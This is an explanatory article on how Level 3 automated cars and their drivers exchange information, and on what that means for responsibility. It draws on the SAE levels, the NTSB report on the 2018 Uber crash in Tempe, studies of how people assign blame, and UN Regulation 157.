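# Information Exchange Between Level 3 Automated Cars and Their Drivers, and What It Does for Responsibility

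## What Level 3 driving asks of the car and the driver

In Level 3, or conditional driving automation, a car drives itself under set conditions while a person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. The name comes from J3016, a vocabulary that SAE International, an engineering association, first issued in 2014 and has since revised several times. J3016 sorts driving features into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). Carmakers, policymakers and journalists have adopted the level numbers.

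Level 3 is the only level of automation at which the driver may stop watching the road but still has a regular part in driving the car. Whether it is fair to hold the driver responsible for that part depends largely on the information the car and driver exchange. The driver has to learn from the car what it is doing, what its limits are and when it needs help, and the car has to have some evidence that the driver is able to help.

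### Who drives, who watches, who steps in

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who drives, who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning whoever responds when the system can no longer drive.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | System steers and controls speed; the person does the rest | System | System |
| Who watches the road | Person | System | System |
| Who is the fallback | Person, at any moment | Person, after a request | System |

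SAE International (2021) describes the driver's role in a one-page chart. The Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise" the features. The Level 3 entry reads "When the feature requests, you must drive", and Level 4 features "will not require you to take over driving". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, writes in *Levels of Automation* that at Level 3 the system drives and "you must be available to take over upon request".

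SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. A level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so a car can switch between Level 2 and Level 3 during a trip, and the driver's duties change each time. The levels also describe the roles people are expected to perform, even if they don't perform them, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

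The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, has a new one-line description of Level 3 that includes "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The word "evident" matters because a tyre can lose air, or a wheel bearing fail, without the driving system detecting it. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, concedes in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that in rare cases of mechanical failure the feature may issue no request, and the driver must still take over. So a driver who is allowed to watch a film must also notice if the car pulls to one side. How reliably an absorbed person would do so is an open question, and the driver's duty looks weakest in this situation.

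### One motorway trip

An example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a commuter joins a motorway in a car with the type of Level 3 feature that ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), standard ISO 23792-1, calls a motorway chauffeur system. The commuter steers on the slip road with the system off, because slip roads lie outside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its maker designed it. Once the car is on the main carriageway and every condition is met, the system becomes available and the commuter switches it on.

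Several of the safety principles for this stage come from a research consortium of Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen, whose results Tellis presents in the slides *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. The driver starts the automation. The system confirms that it is inside its domain and displays a sign for as long as it is driving. A commuter who sees the sign can then open a laptop.

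The car then approaches a limit of the conditions in which the system can drive. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives three examples: a traffic jam clears, the limited-access highway is about to end, or a snowstorm begins. The amount of warning varies widely, since a map shows the end of a motorway many kilometres ahead, while snow may leave a minute and a failed sensor almost nothing. In each case the system issues a takeover request, the signal that the person must resume driving. (SAE's term is "request to intervene"; UN and British rules use "transition demand".) The time budget is the time from the request until the system can no longer drive. The takeover time, which experimenters have measured at length, is the time the commuter needs to put the laptop away, look up, understand the traffic and resume control. A handover works if the takeover time is no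 longer than the time budget.

During that interval the system keeps driving. Under the consortium's principles, it hands over only on verified control inputs from the driver, so a knee knocking the wheel should not trigger a handover. If nobody takes over, the car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a reasonably safe stopping place by itself. According to Tellis, Level 3 sensing must be as good as Level 4 sensing, except that it does not have to find a "safe harbor". A Level 3 car may therefore stop in a live lane.

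### Readiness is not vigilance

A Level 2 driver must be vigilant continuously, which means watching for rare events over long periods. A Level 3 driver does not have to be vigilant while the system is driving, but must be awake, in the seat, and able to notice a request and resume driving in time. The consortium described the Level 2 driver's task as "object and event detection and response" and the Level 3 driver's as "automation alert detection and response".

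A claim that a display or alarm gives a Level 3 driver "better vigilance" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the driver is more ready to take over, or that the driver looks up at the road shortly before a takeover. It can also mean that the driver happened to notice something the car had missed. That would be welcome, but a carmaker that relied on it would be selling a Level 2 system as Level 3.

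People are poor at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, which is a good reason not to ask them to do it. Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues interviewed twelve human-factors researchers in 2015 for *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (2017). One of them, Neville Stanton, pointed to decades of research showing that people struggle to sustain attention over long tasks. The longer they watch, the more of the rare signals they typically miss or catch late, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Trying harder does not prevent this for long, and a more reliable machine makes it worse because the watcher has less to find.

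In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this and related problems as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave that operator the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest, and add the job of monitoring the machine. Because the operator also loses practice, better automation may make the operator's contribution more important while leaving the operator less prepared to make it.

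Level 3 removes the irony about monitoring but not the one about stepping in. After twenty minutes of email, the commuter has to take over just when the system has reached its limit. Stanton's example of a takeover going badly was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected without showing the crew what had happened. The pilots' own inputs then put the aircraft into a stall. Another interviewee, Thierry Bellet, pointed to situation awareness, the grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Drivers who have been away from the task have to rebuild it, and Bellet thought this called for lower speeds and wider safety margins, which would reduce road capacity.

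Stanton went further and argued that automated cars make sense only if drivers need neither drive nor supervise and carry no liability. On that view, Level 3 is a mistake in principle. The interviews are expert opinion from before any Level 3 car was on sale, so they identify the hazard but don't measure it. Carmakers were hardly more confident at the time, and their consortium concluded that the Level 3 interface, the means of bringing back a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road, "requires invention".

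### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection

A driver might not answer the request. In SAE International's 2016 edition of J3016, the Level 3 fallback was the driver's job alone. The system issued its request, waited an appropriate time and disengaged. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) argue that Level 3, defined this way, is not worth building. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use and criticise the SAE levels, counts Inagaki and Sheridan among those who have tried to repair Level 3's treatment of the driver's authority and involvement.

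Inagaki and Sheridan compare four designs of takeover request:

- **Let go.** The driver has T seconds to resume driving, and after T seconds the system disengages whatever the driver has done. This is how they read the 2016 definition.
- **Carry on.** The driver has the same T seconds, but the system disengages only once it has confirmed that the driver is driving. Otherwise it continues within its powers, possibly to a stop.
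- **Veto.** The driver may refuse. After a refusal the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition; after silence it lets go.
- **At once.** The driver must take over immediately, because the system is about to disengage.

Let *p* be the probability that the driver resumes driving within T seconds, *a* the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit when the system deals with the situation itself, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. The expected values of the first two designs are then

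U(let go) = *p·a* − (1 − *p*)*·c*

U(carry on) = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b*

and carrying on is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever there is any chance that the driver fails to respond. The veto falls in between. If a driver uses it with probability *v*, it adds *v*(*b* + *c*) to the value of letting go, a quantity that Inagaki and Sheridan call the value of veto power. It helps the driver who hears the request and doubts being able to cope, and who under the 2016 scheme could express that doubt only by doing nothing. "At once" comes last, since fewer drivers manage it and those who do drive worse.

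They propose that SAE either restore a category from its 2014 edition, placing it between Levels 3 and 4, or rewrite Level 3 so that the system may perform the fallback when the driver does not. In the 2014 category, the system alerts the driver several seconds ahead and can still reach a minimal risk condition if the driver fails to respond. They also consider a car that brakes gently as it issues the request, which gains time and also acts as a signal. Under "carry on" this helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. If the system would handle the emergency better than a startled human, getting more drivers to take over does harm.

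The proof is valid but rather thin, because it rests almost entirely on the premise that a car under some control is better than a car under none, which few engineers would dispute. It also depends on *p* being equal in the two designs. Drivers who learn that the car will stop by itself may come to treat the request as optional. If that lowers *p* by *d*, the advantage of carrying on shrinks by *d*(*a* − *b*), and it could vanish if the automatic stop is poor enough. Only observing real drivers can show how large *d* is.

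The current definition also has merits. SAE wrote J3016 to describe features and states that it is not a safety standard, so nothing in it stops a maker from adding an automatic stop. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) presented the 2021 revision as chiefly a clarification of the line between Levels 3 and 4, but it also moved some way towards the critics. *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (Butcher, 2021) reported that the revision allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3, and one of the revision's diagrams shows the car using a "failure mitigation strategy, such as stop-in-lane", when the user does not respond. Keeping the driver as the named fallback also makes sense if the car's last resort is to stop in a motorway lane in fog, because someone still needs to be awake.

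The objection holds only as a point about labelling. A car that stops and a car that gives up control can both be Level 3, so a buyer cannot tell from the label alone which kind a car is. Kim and colleagues do not think a clearly better scheme is easy to find.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue over who is responsible for a Level 3 car often mean different things by "responsible". *Duty* is what a role requires of someone in advance, such as staying awake. *Causation* concerns what brought an event about, and a worn brake pad can be responsible in this sense. *Moral blame* is the judgement that a person did wrong without an adequate excuse. *Legal liability* determines who must pay or be punished, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

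Causal responsibility, blame and legal liability for a crash can easily fall on different parties. Suppose a Level 3 system fails to detect a stationary lorry and hits it without issuing a takeover request, while the driver is reading. The system's error caused the crash, and it would be hard to blame the driver, who had no duty to watch the road. Liability depends on the country. In China, a draft law reported in August would make the carmaker liable while Level 3 functions are active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). German and British law divide responsibility differently and give the takeover request much weight.

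A person's own *feeling* of responsibility is separate from the four and may match none of them. Kim and colleagues cite survey research by Harms and others, which found that system names containing "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. It also found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet entered the European market. A driver who believes this about a Level 2 car has given up a duty they still have.

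Philosophers usually require control and knowledge for moral blame. The person must have had a real chance to act otherwise, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what the situation called for. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under force or through ignorance. The design of a car's messages affects whether a driver meets them. Suppose the motorway ends in ten seconds. A chime sounds, the display shows the exit and the words "take over", and a driver who is awake and has noticed goes on typing. That driver had control and knowledge, and blame seems fair. If the same message came one second before the end, the driver would have knowledge but not control. If the car gave ten seconds' warning but showed only a small amber icon that the driver had never seen before, the driver would have control but not knowledge. In a silent failure, which the car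 does not announce, the driver usually has neither.

Ignorance does not always excuse a driver. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot hear the chime, but we may still blame them for setting off exhausted. That blame is fair only if they already knew, when they set off, that Level 3 does not permit sleep. Drivers therefore need to learn some things before the trip, from a salesperson, a manual or a first-use tutorial. The consortium listed what a Level 3 driver must understand in advance: that the driver is responsible for watching for vehicle failures; that the system will drop to a lower level if the driver asks to take over; that a request from the system means the driver must drive; and that the system will then stay in control only for a limited time. The conditions apply to engineers as well. They choose the time budget and the wording months before anyone presses the button, with far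 more time to think than the driver will have.

### What passes between car and driver

The messages fall into ten kinds by content. Most affect what the driver knows. Messages from the driver to the car have more to do with control, because they let the system adapt its request, or its decision to stop, to the individual driver.

| Direction | Kind | Example on the motorway | What it contributes |
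|---|---|---|---|
| Car to driver | Mode | A light shows that the system is driving | Which duties apply now |
| | Limits | "Available up to junction 14" | When those duties will change |
| | Confidence | A gauge falls as lane markings fade | How likely a request is |
| | Intention | "Moving to the right lane" | What to expect of the car |
| | Request | Chime, flashing display, tug on the belt | That the driver must act, and by when |
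| | Reason | "Roadworks ahead" | Where to look and what to do |
| Driver to car | Readiness | A camera detects open eyes and an upright posture | Whether a handover can succeed |
| | Approval | The driver confirms or refuses an overtaking manoeuvre | A say without taking the wheel |
| | Knowledge | The driver reports that the obstacle is an empty bag | Facts the sensors lack |
| | Intention | The driver signals a wish to leave at the next exit | Time to prepare a handover |

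The twelve researchers in Kyriakidis and colleagues broadly agreed that cars up to Level 4 should inform their drivers of capabilities and operating status, which covers mode and limits. Research on trust supports messages about confidence. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, cite Lee and See's finding that people rely on automation appropriately when they understand well what it can do and how the context changes that. But more messages are not always better, because a driver who has learned to ignore a display that shows too many may also ignore a request to take over.

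*Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO/TR 19560:2025), classifies the messages exchanged between users and systems of Level 3 and above. Direction A covers messages from the system to the user, and direction B covers those from the user to the system. The report then grades each notification by time criticality, which is how soon it matters, and by safety criticality. The safety scale runs from messages that need an action or a response, through changes the user should be aware of, down to information for comfort or convenience.

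For direction A this yields six categories, and the boundary between the two most urgent ones affects whether the driver can be blamed. Category A-1 covers sudden departures from the operational design domain and serious malfunctions in which the driver has no time to react. The system can only announce its own decision, for example that it is carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In category A-2a it requests a takeover or some other appropriate action. An A-1 message arrives too late for the driver to take control, so a driver who does nothing after receiving one has not failed at anything. An A-2a message can create a duty to act, provided that the driver really has time to respond.

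ISO does not recommend how to present any of this, whether by light, sound or vibration. It does address phone use, since a Level 3 driver is quite likely to be looking at a phone. If the phone is paired with the car, the system can send critical messages to its screen. The phone can also supplement the car's own sensors by sending back information on whether the driver is in a condition to drive.

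## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, not a Level 3 product. The group paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit at the wheel. She had to watch the road for the whole trip, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Although the system did all the driving, her duty was close to that of a Level 2 driver.

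The crash is relevant to Level 3 because the car had information that its operator did not get. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The last six seconds

The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, well away from any crosswalk. (Lidar, in the table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

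| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar: unknown object, static | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, static | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
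| 2.6 | Bicycle, static | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown | |
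| 0.02 | System disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one, and its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it treated the object as static or predicted that it would follow its lane. The software therefore never predicted a collision from several seconds of measurements of something moving steadily towards the car's path.

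Uber's engineers added the one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take control in that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, it would brake up to its limit. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

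### What an earlier alert would have allowed

Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB subtracted this from the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact, and estimated that full braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of detection. The car could have braked somewhat later, because it covers less ground while braking than at constant speed. Its stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*, is about 70 feet, and Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar detected her. The car could have traveled the other 280 feet at 44 mph, which takes a little over four seconds, and still have stopped in time.

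An alert at first detection would have given Vasquez roughly four seconds to look up, find Herzberg and brake. There is some evidence that she would have managed it. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. But one response to a routine message is weak evidence, and finding a pedestrian in the dark is harder than taking hold of a wheel.

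An alert at 5.6 seconds was hardly realistic anyway. At that point the software had registered a vehicle outside the car's path, and an operator would soon ignore alarms about every such object. Later alerts are more plausible, but they leave less time:

- Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing mid-block. It identified Herzberg as a pedestrian on a collision course 4.5 seconds before impact. An alert then would have left about 3.4 seconds before full braking had to begin.
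- Volvo's own collision warning, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in Volvo's simulation, leaving about 1.4 seconds.
- An alert at 1.2 seconds, when Uber's system recognised the emergency, would have left about a tenth of a second.

A warning one second earlier would therefore not have let a distracted person stop the car. The more serious fault came earlier, when the software kept discarding the history that would have justified a warning.

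An earlier alert could have helped an attentive operator too. The car was still coming out of a bend when its radar detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lanes. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the car was on the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and 1.7 seconds after the radar did. Such a driver would still have had two to four seconds to react. The street lighting was adequate, though the widely shown dashcam video makes the road look darker than investigators found it.

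### The Board's findings and the prosecution

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet logged no input from her.

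The Board called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The Board also found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it, and it named the company's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Through the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them.

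Uber's system was designed not to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, which also increased the risk. So did disabling Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. The companies had technical reasons for disabling them, since the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. But Uber did not replace all the functions it had removed. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

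The Board also listed as factors Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which the methamphetamine in her blood may have influenced. After the crash Uber put a second person back in each car, dropped the one-second delay and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

The Board establishes causes and by law does not assign blame. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors brought no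 criminal charges against the company or its officials, according to Streetsblog's *Report: Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when such a car endangers others. It probably isn't, but Vasquez's job did not depend on instant reactions, and she needed them only because she had not been watching.

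### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

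In one of Elish's main cases, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not think operators are blamed after every failure. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

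Elish applied the idea to Tempe before the Board published its final report or anyone was charged. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the backup driver, Vasquez. Press coverage also shifted towards her after video of her looking down became public.

The facts that emerged later fit the concept only in part. Control and knowledge, the usual conditions for blame, were both largely present. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear view, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross mid-block. She also knew that Uber banned phones. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with bad instruments, whereas she was watching a show. Nor does the missing alert excuse her, because her job was to watch the road without one. (A Level 3 driver in the same seat would have had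 no such duty, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would have been no use at all.)

But blaming Vasquez does not clear Uber's managers, who controlled the crew size, the camera checks and the Volvo systems. They knew operators used phones, having already caught 18 doing so, and still left one person to do the monitoring alone at night. The case for blaming her is sound, but prosecuting only her is much harder to justify, and in that narrower sense she did serve as a crumple zone.

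### How observers divide blame

Elish's argument rests on case histories, which can't show whether people in general blame machines less than humans. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested this with invented crashes, using data collected in 2017, before Herzberg's death. In their first study, 786 US residents each read about one of four kinds of car. Every car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and correct its errors, and each driver could be a human or a machine.

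In one story, the main driver kept going towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had erred. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings followed similar patterns, so the researchers combined them.

| Main driver / monitor | Rating of main driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
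| Human / machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine / human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine / machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The third row describes the arrangement in Tempe. The human monitor scored about 15 points higher than the machine that was driving. In a second study, with 779 people, the gap was about 11 points (70.2 for the monitor and 59.5 for the machine), and a machine driving alone scored 75.6 for the same error.

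The effect appeared only when human and machine had both erred. In a story where the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, the second driver scored between 81 and 87 in the first study, whether human or machine. In a third study, with 973 participants, the drivers in the story had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and there was no significant difference between human and machine.

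Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers after crashes of this kind, and that national safety rules may have to compensate. They also describe blame as shifting from the machine to the human, but their figures support this less well. A human monitor scored practically the same beside a machine (72.7) as beside another human (74.0), while the machine's score fell by about ten points when its partner was human. Observers seem to blame the machine less without blaming the person more, which is a milder bias than the one Elish describes.

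The stories also left out most of what makes the Tempe crash hard to judge, including the phone, the missing alert and the employer who rarely checked. The experiments therefore can't show whether observers would blame a person less if they knew the car had given no warning. The paper labels the machine-driven car with a human monitor as Level 3, but a person who must catch the machine's errors has a Level 2 duty, so the scores may not apply to drivers who are allowed to look away.

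More recent work suggests that people on board can be blamed for a crash even when they have no driving to do. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about ambulances that need nobody at the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board and eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. The sample is tiny, and the answers may reflect a sense of professional duty more than a view of machines. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

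## What UN and Chinese vehicle rules make the car tell the driver

Vehicle rules set part of what a Level 3 car must signal and when, so its makers have less freedom than Uber's engineers, who decided for themselves when the Tempe car would alert its operator. The most detailed of these rules is UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping systems, which has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two broader rules on automated driving, and five weeks later China issued a mandatory national standard.

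Regulation 157 requires specific signals, some with deadlines in seconds. The newer UN rules rely more on manufacturers to show that their designs are safe.

### Signals while the car is driving

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers vehicles that keep to their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version had a limit of 60 km/h. A car now qualifies for higher speeds only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which gives it a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

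The driver switches the system on with a dedicated control. If the system is unavailable, the car must show this at least visually, though it need not give the reason. Once the system is active, the car displays a symbol, such as a steering wheel with "A" or "AUTO", and a second sign that the driver can easily notice from the corner of the eye. The regulation suggests putting the second sign in a prominent part of the instrument display or in a strip on the rim of the steering wheel. Both signs stay constant in normal operation, so a driver who is reading may notice when the second one changes colour or starts to flash.

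The car must also signal faults, lane changes and emergency manoeuvres. An emergency manoeuvre is hard braking (more than 5 m/s²) or a swerve to avoid or soften an imminent collision. The car need only signal it visually, and ISO classifies this signal as an A-1 message, which requires nothing of the driver.

### From the request to a standstill

When the system needs the driver back, the regulation sets out this sequence:

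| Time after the request starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a picture of hands and a steering wheel; add a sound, a vibration or other haptic signal, or both; change the "active" sign; stop films and games on its own screens; keep driving |
| By 4 s | Escalate the warning and include a haptic signal, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over; change the signal again, for example to flashing red; switch on the hazard lights |
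| Standstill | Switch the system off; leave the hazard lights on; stay put until someone drives the car away |

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum in seconds. The system may slow the car in the meantime but should not normally stop it. During the minimal risk manoeuvre, it aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the manoeuvre is complete, the system stays off until someone restarts the car.

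How early the request comes depends on its cause. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that, if the driver doesn't respond, it can carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre and stop before the exit. A car holding 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the request at least about 520 metres before the exit, and if the driver doesn't respond, it stops about 19 seconds later. At 60 km/h the figures are 200 metres and 14 seconds.

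The car must issue the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. At 130 km/h the car's sensors must reach at least 150 metres ahead, which is about four seconds of travel, so the driver may get far less than ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry.

Regulation 157 requires the car to handle the lorry itself. At any speed at which the system may operate, it must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help. It must also keep driving throughout a takeover request. Uber's design instead relied on its operator during the one-second delay. Under the regulation, a takeover request is mainly a way to end the automated part of the trip, and the car does not rely on the driver to avoid a sudden collision. Experiments can test whether ten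 seconds is enough for someone absorbed in a film to take over.

Severe failures, such as brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure or the breakdown of an essential control unit, are the exception. The car may then begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once, so the driver gets the least warning in these cases. The system may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements by then, and it need only aim to transfer control safely to the driver. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way.

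### Who is driving after the request

Regulation 157 adopts something close to the design that Inagaki and Sheridan called "carry on". The system stays on if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. During a request, the driver can switch it off by taking hold of the wheel, but only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. Steering firmly enough to override the system also switches it off, as does braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the driver uses a button, it must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press.

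The car must also interpret driver actions that it did not request. If the driver presses a pedal beyond a set threshold or uses the indicator, the car issues a takeover request. When a commuter indicates for the next exit, for example, the car in effect treats this as a sign that the automated part of the trip is over and asks them to drive. The system may weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

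Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to lane centring or any other continuous driver assistance. It may gradually reduce some steering support while the driver gets used to steering again. A driver who has taken over therefore has the whole driving task and doesn't have to work out whether the car is still steering. The carmakers' consortium had assumed that the car would drop to a lower level of automation instead.

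The rule on films and games applies only to the car's own displays, where such activities must stop as soon as the request begins. It does not prevent the driver from continuing to read a novel or use their own laptop. The haptic warning at four seconds matters most for such a driver, who may be wearing headphones and looking at neither the dashboard nor the road.

### What the car records

Every car under Regulation 157 carries a data recorder to establish how the system and the driver interacted. It logs each activation and deactivation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions. It also logs when the system weakened or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry has a date, a time, a reason where one applies and a link to the software version. The data must survive a severe crash and resist tampering.

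The log records which of eight reasons triggered a takeover request: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unbuckled belt, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, the accelerator or the indicator. An investigator can therefore tell requests caused by the road from those caused by the driver.

The log contains less information about how good the warning was. The required entries do not include the escalation at four seconds, or which sound and picture the car produced. Times need only be accurate to within one second either way, which is coarse compared with the four seconds the rule allows. An investigator could use the entries for the request and the start of the minimal risk manoeuvre to establish roughly how long the driver had to respond, but would need other evidence to establish whether the driver noticed anything.

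The newer UN rules may add images to the recorded data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an amendment to the draft from May 2026 that specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If a crash came at the end of a ten-second request, the images would miss the first three seconds of the request.

### The 2026 UN rules

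Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted on 24 June 2026 to establish Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 on automated driving systems. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation does not bind carmakers by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory then starts its own process for bringing some or all of it into national law.

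A parallel text, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

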